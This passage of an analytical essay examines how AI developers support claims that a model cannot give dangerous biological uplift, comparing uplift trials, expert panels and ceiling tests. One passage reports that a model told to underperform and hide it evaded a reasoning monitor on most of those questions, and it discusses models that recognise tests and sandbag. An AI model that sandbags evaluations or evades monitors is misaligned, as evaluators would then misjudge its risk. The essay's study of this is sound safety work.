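| Mythos 5.1 | 5 crop teams, a group of fellows | None described |

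The CB-2 threshold is now about replacing experts, so Anthropic could reasonably say that uplift over the internet is no longer very informative about it. But judging whether the model can replace experts also requires a comparison, with specialists who work without the model, and none of these trials and exercises included one. Some of the automated tests did have an expert baseline. Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers on the RNA task and scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, on which experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, because they are short and well specified. Even so, the model has generally equalled or beaten experts where Anthropic has measured them working unaided, and the evidence that it cannot replace them comes from tests that lacked this measurement.

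### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent analysis of the published evidence, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticizes how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

One concern is that the decision depends too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in all and only three in chemistry. For example, one of the chemistry experts found the model useless, while the other two found it as good as a specialist. The review recommends recruiting more experts. It also recommends new automated tests, because human sessions are slow and may become impractical as models improve faster.

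The reviewers suspect that Anthropic did not get the model's best performance on the RNA task. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers put specialists' pay at $150 to $250 an hour and estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Pay for two to three hours would be 6 to 15 times the $50, but the model also had a powerful processor that the $50 does not cover.

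Anthropic's results partly support this suspicion. In a second version of the task, the company gave models two million tokens, 24 hours of tool use and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The earlier reports may account for much of the gain, so the result does not show what a larger budget alone would do. The review sensibly recommends that Anthropic publish scores at several budgets. But a higher score would probably not have changed the decision, because the model had already done very well on this task and Anthropic had given more weight to the experts' complaints.

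The most serious criticism is that no third party saw all the evidence on biological and chemical risks and drew its own conclusion before release, although outside experts took part in the tests. Anthropic did arrange such a check for AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The review proposes something similar for biology and cites SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

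This criticism seems right, particularly for a decision that rests on judgement. An outsider can recalculate a trial's confidence interval from a few published numbers, but would have to read the sessions, which Anthropic does not publish, to judge whether an expert's complaint about "poor strategic judgment" is disqualifying.

The decision about Mythos 5.1 also affected how Anthropic assessed later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks afterwards, places that model below CB-2 largely because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Comparing a new model with an older one saves much expert time, but any error in the older model's assessment carries over to the new one. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. The contents list of its card for Opus 5, an earlier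 model, includes only automated tests for biology.

### Mythos 5.2 and the missing cut-off

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, along with a version for general use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the general-use version as having strong biology safeguards. The company again placed the model below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of two team exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals, with 16 participants each.

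A team with expertise in bacterial viruses wrote the highest-rated report. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both results favour the substitution claim, because experts still did best and even their best plan was far from workable. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

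The graders thought that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both figures are far below the 72.5 days that graders estimated for Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so the difference must come largely from the tasks or the graders. Such estimates are of little use for comparing models unless the tasks and graders stay the same. In one exercise 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of the 16 did.

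Teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to its products and tools. An attacker with better software might avoid some of these problems, so the exercises may have understated what the model could do.

Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement took the model over the threshold. But he expects somebody to eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses, and he doubts that Anthropic's method will detect the change in advance. He also asks what score would have led Anthropic to a different decision.

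For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's cut-off for the human tests was a third of the experts giving a 4, or a single plan that was both heavily uplifted and credible. Its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 give cut-offs for the automated tests but none for the human ones. The crop exercise had no cut-off under the April rules either, so when generalists beat world-leading specialists in June, Anthropic had to decide afterwards how much weight to give that result. A cut-off set before the exercise would have let outsiders check whether the company kept to its own standard. It could have specified, for example, how small the specialists' lead must be before Anthropic treats the model as a substitute for them.

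## Which evidence supports which inability claim

The ratings from Anthropic's expert panel supported the claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace scarce experts, but its crop exercise counted against it. Neither result is much evidence of how far the model raises a novice's chance of success, because measuring that requires a different comparison. The table pairs each claim with its evidence. It separates marginal claims about the average user from those about every user, because the first can be true when the second is false.

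| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Y(u,m) is close to zero for everyone in the stated class | Repeated failure, with a helpful-only model, by testers at least as able as that class | A trial that finds no significant uplift |
| Marginal, on average | The average of Y(u,m) − Y(u,0) is below a stated margin | A randomized trial whose whole confidence interval is below the margin | Experts' ratings of how much the model helped |
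| Marginal, for every user | Nobody in the class gains more than the margin | A performance ceiling below the margin | A low average uplift |
| Substitution | Y(novice,m) is lower than Y(expert,0) | Novices with the model and experts without it, on the same task | An internet-only control group, or a panel of experts who all have the model |

### How the ceiling limits uplift

A success rate can't be negative, so a user's uplift is never larger than that user's success rate with the model. The ceiling, C, is by definition the highest success rate anyone can reach with the model. Therefore

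Y(u,m) − Y(u,0) ≤ Y(u,m) ≤ C.

If C is 3%, nobody gains more than three percentage points. This bound is useful only if C is the ceiling for the people named in the claim, using any method open to them. The ceiling for all of humanity would be too high to be useful on any task that some specialist can already do unaided.

The inequality also means that a large uplift implies a high ceiling. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, the low end of the interval for uplift was about 24 percentage points, so the ceiling for people like those participants is at least about 24%. But a low average uplift, or none at all, is compatible with any ceiling.

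A low ceiling is therefore more useful to a developer, but much harder to establish. Anyone can calculate the margin of error in a trial's estimate of average uplift, whereas a value for C depends on the argument that expert testers can stand in for attackers. If that argument is wrong, the inequality still holds, but the developer has used the wrong value for C.

A low ceiling also limits the difference between the success rates with and without the model, but not their ratio. If one beginner in 10,000 succeeds without the model and three in 100 succeed with it, the model has multiplied the chance of success by 300 while adding less than three percentage points. And 3% is not low if many people try. If 100 attackers each tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 95%.

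Ratios also have a maximum, 1/Y(u,0), because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed that this may have been a problem in Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4. The internet group's baseline was 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold increase, or 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, no model could have crossed that threshold. Ho and Berg could not tell whether they were capped, because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

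### What an average gain of two points can hide

Suppose that nobody succeeds at a task without the model and that the average uplift is two percentage points. The ceiling could be as low as 2%, if every user now has a 2% chance of success. It could also be 100%, if one user in fifty has gone from certain failure to certain success and the other forty-nine have gained nothing.

If each participant attempts the task once, a trial cannot distinguish a model that gives everyone a 2% chance of success from one that lets 2% of people succeed every time, because about 2% of the model group succeeds either way. Repeated tasks would reveal the difference. If 75 people each attempted ten similar tasks, both models would produce about 15 successes, but these would be spread over about 14 people if everyone had the same chance and would come from only one or two people if the gains were concentrated.

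Gains concentrated among a few users are more worrying in one respect, because other people can copy what the successful users did. Gains spread equally across users are worse if attackers keep trying, because someone with a 2% chance at each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

A low average still limits how many people can gain a lot. If the model never makes anyone worse, the share of users who gain at least g points is at most the average uplift divided by g. With an average of two points, no more than 4% of users can have gained 50 points or more. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of the interval was about seven points, so up to 14% of such novices could have gained 50 points or more. This weak limit fails if the model misleads some users, because their losses can cancel other people's gains in the average.

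### Four combinations of ceiling and uplift

The next table shows which claims can still be made when the ceiling and the average uplift are each high or low. As before, the ceiling is for the people named in the claim.

| Ceiling | Uplift | Absolute claim | Marginal claim | Substitution claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | True | True | True if unaided experts do better than the ceiling |
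| Low | High | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| High | Low | False | True on average, for users like those tested | Depends on the experts |
| High | High | False | False | Depends on the experts |

If a developer's tests seem to show that experts can get little out of a model but that it helps novices a lot, there is a problem with the tests. Suppose experts never get a success rate above 5% from the model, but novices in a trial go from 2% to 30% when they use it. Unless the trial's task was easier or its result was a fluke, the experts missed a good way of using the model, and the developer can no longer treat the experts' failure as evidence of inability.

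A high ceiling with a low uplift is harder to interpret because it can arise in two ways. With a ceiling of 80% and an uplift of two points, novices might succeed 10% of the time without the model and 12% with it. The uplift could then grow to 70 points as they learn to use the model. But they might instead succeed 70% of the time without the model and 72% with it, because the internet already gives them most of what they need. In that case the uplift can't exceed ten points. In general, uplift can grow to at most C − Y(u,0). If a developer reports only the two-point uplift, readers can't tell whether the result is likely to last.

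A substitution claim can still be true when the ceiling and the uplift are both high. For example, the beginners who repaired the boat engine gained 12 percentage points from the model but remained far below the mechanics.

### Why a substitution claim needs its own comparison

An uplift trial with an internet-only control group measures how well novices do with the model, Y(novice,m), and with only the internet, Y(novice,0). An expert panel gives an impression of how well experts do with the model, Y(expert,m). A developer that runs both still doesn't know how well experts do without the model, Y(expert,0), and a substitution claim depends on that.

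A trial that compares only novices with and without a model cannot show whether the model brings them to expert level, because that also depends on how often experts succeed unaided. Suppose the model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 45%. Those novices would still be well below experts who succeed 90% of the time, but slightly above experts who succeed 40% of the time.

Adding a group of unaided experts requires few participants when the claim is true by a wide margin. By the formula for an uplift trial, distinguishing 45% from 90% takes about 14 people per group, or slightly more with an exact test, while distinguishing 45% from 60% takes about 170. An ordinary significance test also rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer here, who has to show that the experts are better. A small or noisy trial will usually fail to show this, but it would make a marginal claim look better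 supported than it is.

The developer also has to choose experts who are as skilled as the specialists in the claim and give them at least as much time as the novices. Otherwise the experts will do worse than they should, and the model will look like a better substitute for expertise than it is. In a safety test this mistake errs on the side of caution, but it can still lead to needless restrictions.

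CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would imply that about 34% of the model group did. This is strong evidence against a marginal claim about writing protocols. It is not evidence about substitution, because the study didn't include virologists for comparison. CSIS also notes that the study concerns writing a protocol, not producing anything.

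CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Results for novices and experts alone would be enough to test claims about both uplift and substitution. Comparing novices with and without the model measures their uplift, and comparing novices who have it with experts who don't tests whether the model can substitute for expertise. Researchers can't recruit a state for a trial, so claims about states must rest on other evidence.

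### How the form of release changes the answer

An uplift trial measures how well people currently use a model with existing tools. This limitation matters less if the developer can still act when people get better at using the model.

Suppose 7% of novices succeed with the internet and 10% with a new model, whose ceiling is 60%. Suppose also that better tools and greater skill close a quarter of the remaining gap between users' success rate and that ceiling every six months. Without any change to the model, the uplift would grow from 3 percentage points at release to about 16 after six months, 25 after a year and 37 after two years.

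If the developer had published the weights, nobody could have recalled the copies, and the first trial, though accurate on the day of release, would have been badly misleading a year later. A marginal claim about an open-weight model has to cover everything users might learn to do with it, so it needs evidence that the model's maximum capability is low, even after further training. OpenAI tried to provide that evidence by testing gpt-oss-120b.

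A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can repeat the trial and restrict the model if uplift has risen, but it may detect the rise late. If it starts a trial every six months, and each one takes two months to run and one to analyse, a rise that occurs just after one trial begins could go unnoticed for about nine months. Someone could also steal the model's weights, which would be as irreversible as releasing them openly.

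Safeguards on a hosted model can change much faster than that. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that, with OpenAI's separate filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test about evading DNA order screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated versions on 6 November, and the one without filters refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Such a change gives the developer of a hosted model something else to rely on when an inability claim fails, though it does not make the claim true.

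### What other developers rely on

In mid-2025, few developers had evidence from trials with people. The Future of Life Institute looked at seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial in biology. Ho and Berg counted about half of OpenAI's biological tests and 80% of Google DeepMind's as automatically graded question sets. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. Amazon has since run its large planning trial, and OpenAI now refers to laboratory uplift studies among its evidence.

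OpenAI no longer claims that its best models fall below its High threshold in biology, which concerns help to novices. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records the company's July 2025 decision to treat that product as High. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and says it wants to prepare early because so much is at stake.

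OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how the company now makes that decision. OpenAI draws on red-teaming, external testing and earlier laboratory studies. It also gives the model four tests of troubleshooting and practical knowledge and compares the scores with those of experts. The model refused to answer many questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

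| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as successes, and two without this adjustment. The adjustment is cautious, but scores from a good helpful-only model would be more informative.

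These tests compare the model alone with unaided experts. They do not measure whether novices gain anything, which is what the High threshold concerns. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution and says that further laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". This is a reasonable use of tests that cannot settle the question, because OpenAI uses them to justify adding safeguards rather than omitting them.

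OpenAI still makes an inability claim about its Critical threshold, which a model would cross by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process without people. The company bases this claim on four tests in which Astra works alone to predict the results of unpublished biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a harmless virus shell would package, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

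The Critical threshold is partly about experts using the model, but no expert used it in any of these four tests. An expert might frame the problem better, combine the model with specialised software or notice which predictions to ignore. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. On one test, the helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests, scored lower than the ordinary one (0.35 against 0.40), so it was not always the better one to test.

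A low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, as a test that OpenAI was retiring shows. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that exactly one would. Astra scored 0.0%. If the score counts exactly correct answers, picking one candidate at random each time would score about 20%. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five targets. The results don't contradict each other, because designing a protein is a different task from choosing one out of five. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the zero that the models couldn't work with binding proteins.

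For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added some evidence from people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of the model without safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary who had no specialised knowledge and was looking for ideas. They concluded that the model had trouble combining known concepts into creative or novel threats.

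The experts in this pilot stood in for a novice and judged the answers, but did not steer the model towards its best performance. Their failure is some evidence about what a novice would get from the model. It is much weaker evidence about the Critical threshold, because a real expert would not limit themselves to minimal prompts. If two independent testers both fail, the 95% upper bound on similar testers' success rate is still 78%.

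Turner also cites a test by Sequitur Research in which the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, and no one steered it once a run had started. This comes closer to testing the part of the Critical threshold about a model working without people. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning, so no score could count for or against its claim.

In an outside assessment, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra far exceeded the median expert on its knowledge tests, scoring about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Compared with earlier models, it found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological ability. These findings support the marginal claim that GPT-6.2 Astra adds little to its very recent predecessors, but not the claim that it adds little to the tools of 2021.

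Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model is Critical in biology but is "not so confident". He worries that models may recognise tests and deliberately do badly. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra give this concern empirical support for tests of a model working alone. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to do this.

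Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks through threat modelling, tests against the company's capability levels, static evaluations and independent external testing. It also considers whether the model recognises tests and underperforms on purpose. A static evaluation gives the model a fixed set of questions and doesn't involve the people whom Google's first uplift level concerns. A low score could support a claim that the model is below this level by suggesting a low ceiling on uplift, but a high score wouldn't show how large the uplift is.

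### Whether to start with ceiling tests or trials

Some of the disagreement about methods is about whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. People who want to measure a model's maximum capability first prefer a false alarm. The proxy tasks are easier than a real weapons project, and the testers are usually more skilled than the attackers, so a model that fails under those conditions is unlikely to help anyone succeed at a real project. Ho and Berg make this argument about question sets. In their view, a low score is a good sign that a model poses minimal additional risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous".

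Failure on a test that is much easier than the real task is good evidence that the model can't do the real task, provided that the testers got close to the model's best performance. This is consistent with Kaur's point that success is stronger evidence than failure when a model works alone, because that point is about whether the model can do the test itself, which success proves.

Developers can also complete ceiling tests in the days or weeks before a release. But the results are reassuring only as long as models fail the tests, and models now beat experts on most of the biology tests in common use. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti notes in his account for METR. A developer that relies on such tests will flag every new model as potentially dangerous, and its safeguards will sometimes block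 legitimate researchers, whether or not novices can use the model to do harm.

The case for starting with trials is that they directly measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies have converged on biological thresholds defined by this kind of uplift for non-experts. A trial can also correct a false alarm, which a high score on a question set cannot do. Righetti reports that the Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But a trial underestimates the risk when its participants use the model badly or, as Ho and Berg warned in 2025, have less time and determination than real attackers.

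Righetti proposes twice-yearly trials, which would combine the approaches over time because each trial would check whether the quick tests in between predict what people can do. He suggests a trial could also run continuously, recruiting new participants as new models come out. He also notes that question sets cost more than they seem to, because models beat most of them within months and someone then has to write harder ones.

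Learning how test scores relate to uplift would take several trials. The Active Site trial provides only one data point: models that did very well on troubleshooting questions produced an uplift somewhere between about −10 and +7 points. A difference between two trials of that size would have to exceed ten points to be statistically significant. Twice-yearly trials could therefore detect a jump to the 15 points that Righetti gives as an example, but would probably miss a steady rise of three points per trial until it had gone on for two years. A continuous trial that recruited 15 people a month would also be slow, because it would need ten months to reach 150 participants, and several models would have been released and replaced in that time.

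Righetti also advises developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to build. Having them ready makes the order of testing less important for a hosted model, because the developer can turn them on when ceiling tests can no longer rule out danger, and relax them only if a trial's confidence interval is below a margin set in advance. This rule risks keeping unnecessary safeguards, which are easy to remove later, to avoid a successful attack, which can't be undone.

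For an open-weight model, ceiling tests have to come first, and a low uplift among today's novices should not outweigh a high ceiling.

### Designs that combine both methods

A single study can estimate both the ceiling and the uplift if every group does the same task. Besides the usual groups of novices with and without the model, the study would include the model alone, experts steering the model, experts working without it, and novices coached in how to use it. The success rates below are invented.

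| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 2% |
| Novices with the model | 5% |
| Coached novices with the model | 20% |
| Model alone | 25% |
| Experts, internet only | 40% |
| Experts steering the model | 60% |

An ordinary trial would include only the two groups of uncoached novices and measure an uplift of three points. If the trial was large enough, a developer with a margin of five points could claim that uplift was acceptably low. The coached novices' uplift of 18 points shows that this claim would stop being true once people learned to use the model. The substitution claim holds with or without coaching, because unaided experts succeed 40% of the time. The model also raises experts' success rate by 20 points, which a trial of novices alone would not have measured.

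All the novices could take the same short course, as in the Active Site trial. The only difference between the two groups with the model would then be the extra coaching, which would use examples from another subject. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would require 75 coached novices. At that trial's average cost per participant, they would add about $930,000, though probably much less in practice because so much of the cost is fixed.

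A model-only group is easy to add for a written task, because running the model is cheap and the developer can do it hundreds of times. For laboratory work, this group requires automated equipment or a simulation like Sequitur's. An expert group is expensive, but a few experts may be enough if their results are far from everyone else's.

A developer with less money could run the groups in stages, starting with experts steering the model. If the experts failed badly, and the developer could show that they were at least as able as the attackers and had really tried, the inequality would put an upper bound on everyone's uplift and the developer would not need a trial. If the experts succeeded, a trial would show whether less skilled people could do the same. The developer would then run the slow, expensive trial only on models where its result could change the decision.

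The developer could also give the experts' best prompts and software to a new group of novices. Suppose experts succeed 60% of the time with a model and novices 5%. If the new group succeeds 50% of the time, someone could remove most of the difference by posting those materials online. If the new group succeeds only 6% of the time, the experts' success depended on judgement that is much harder to pass on, and the low uplift is more likely to last.
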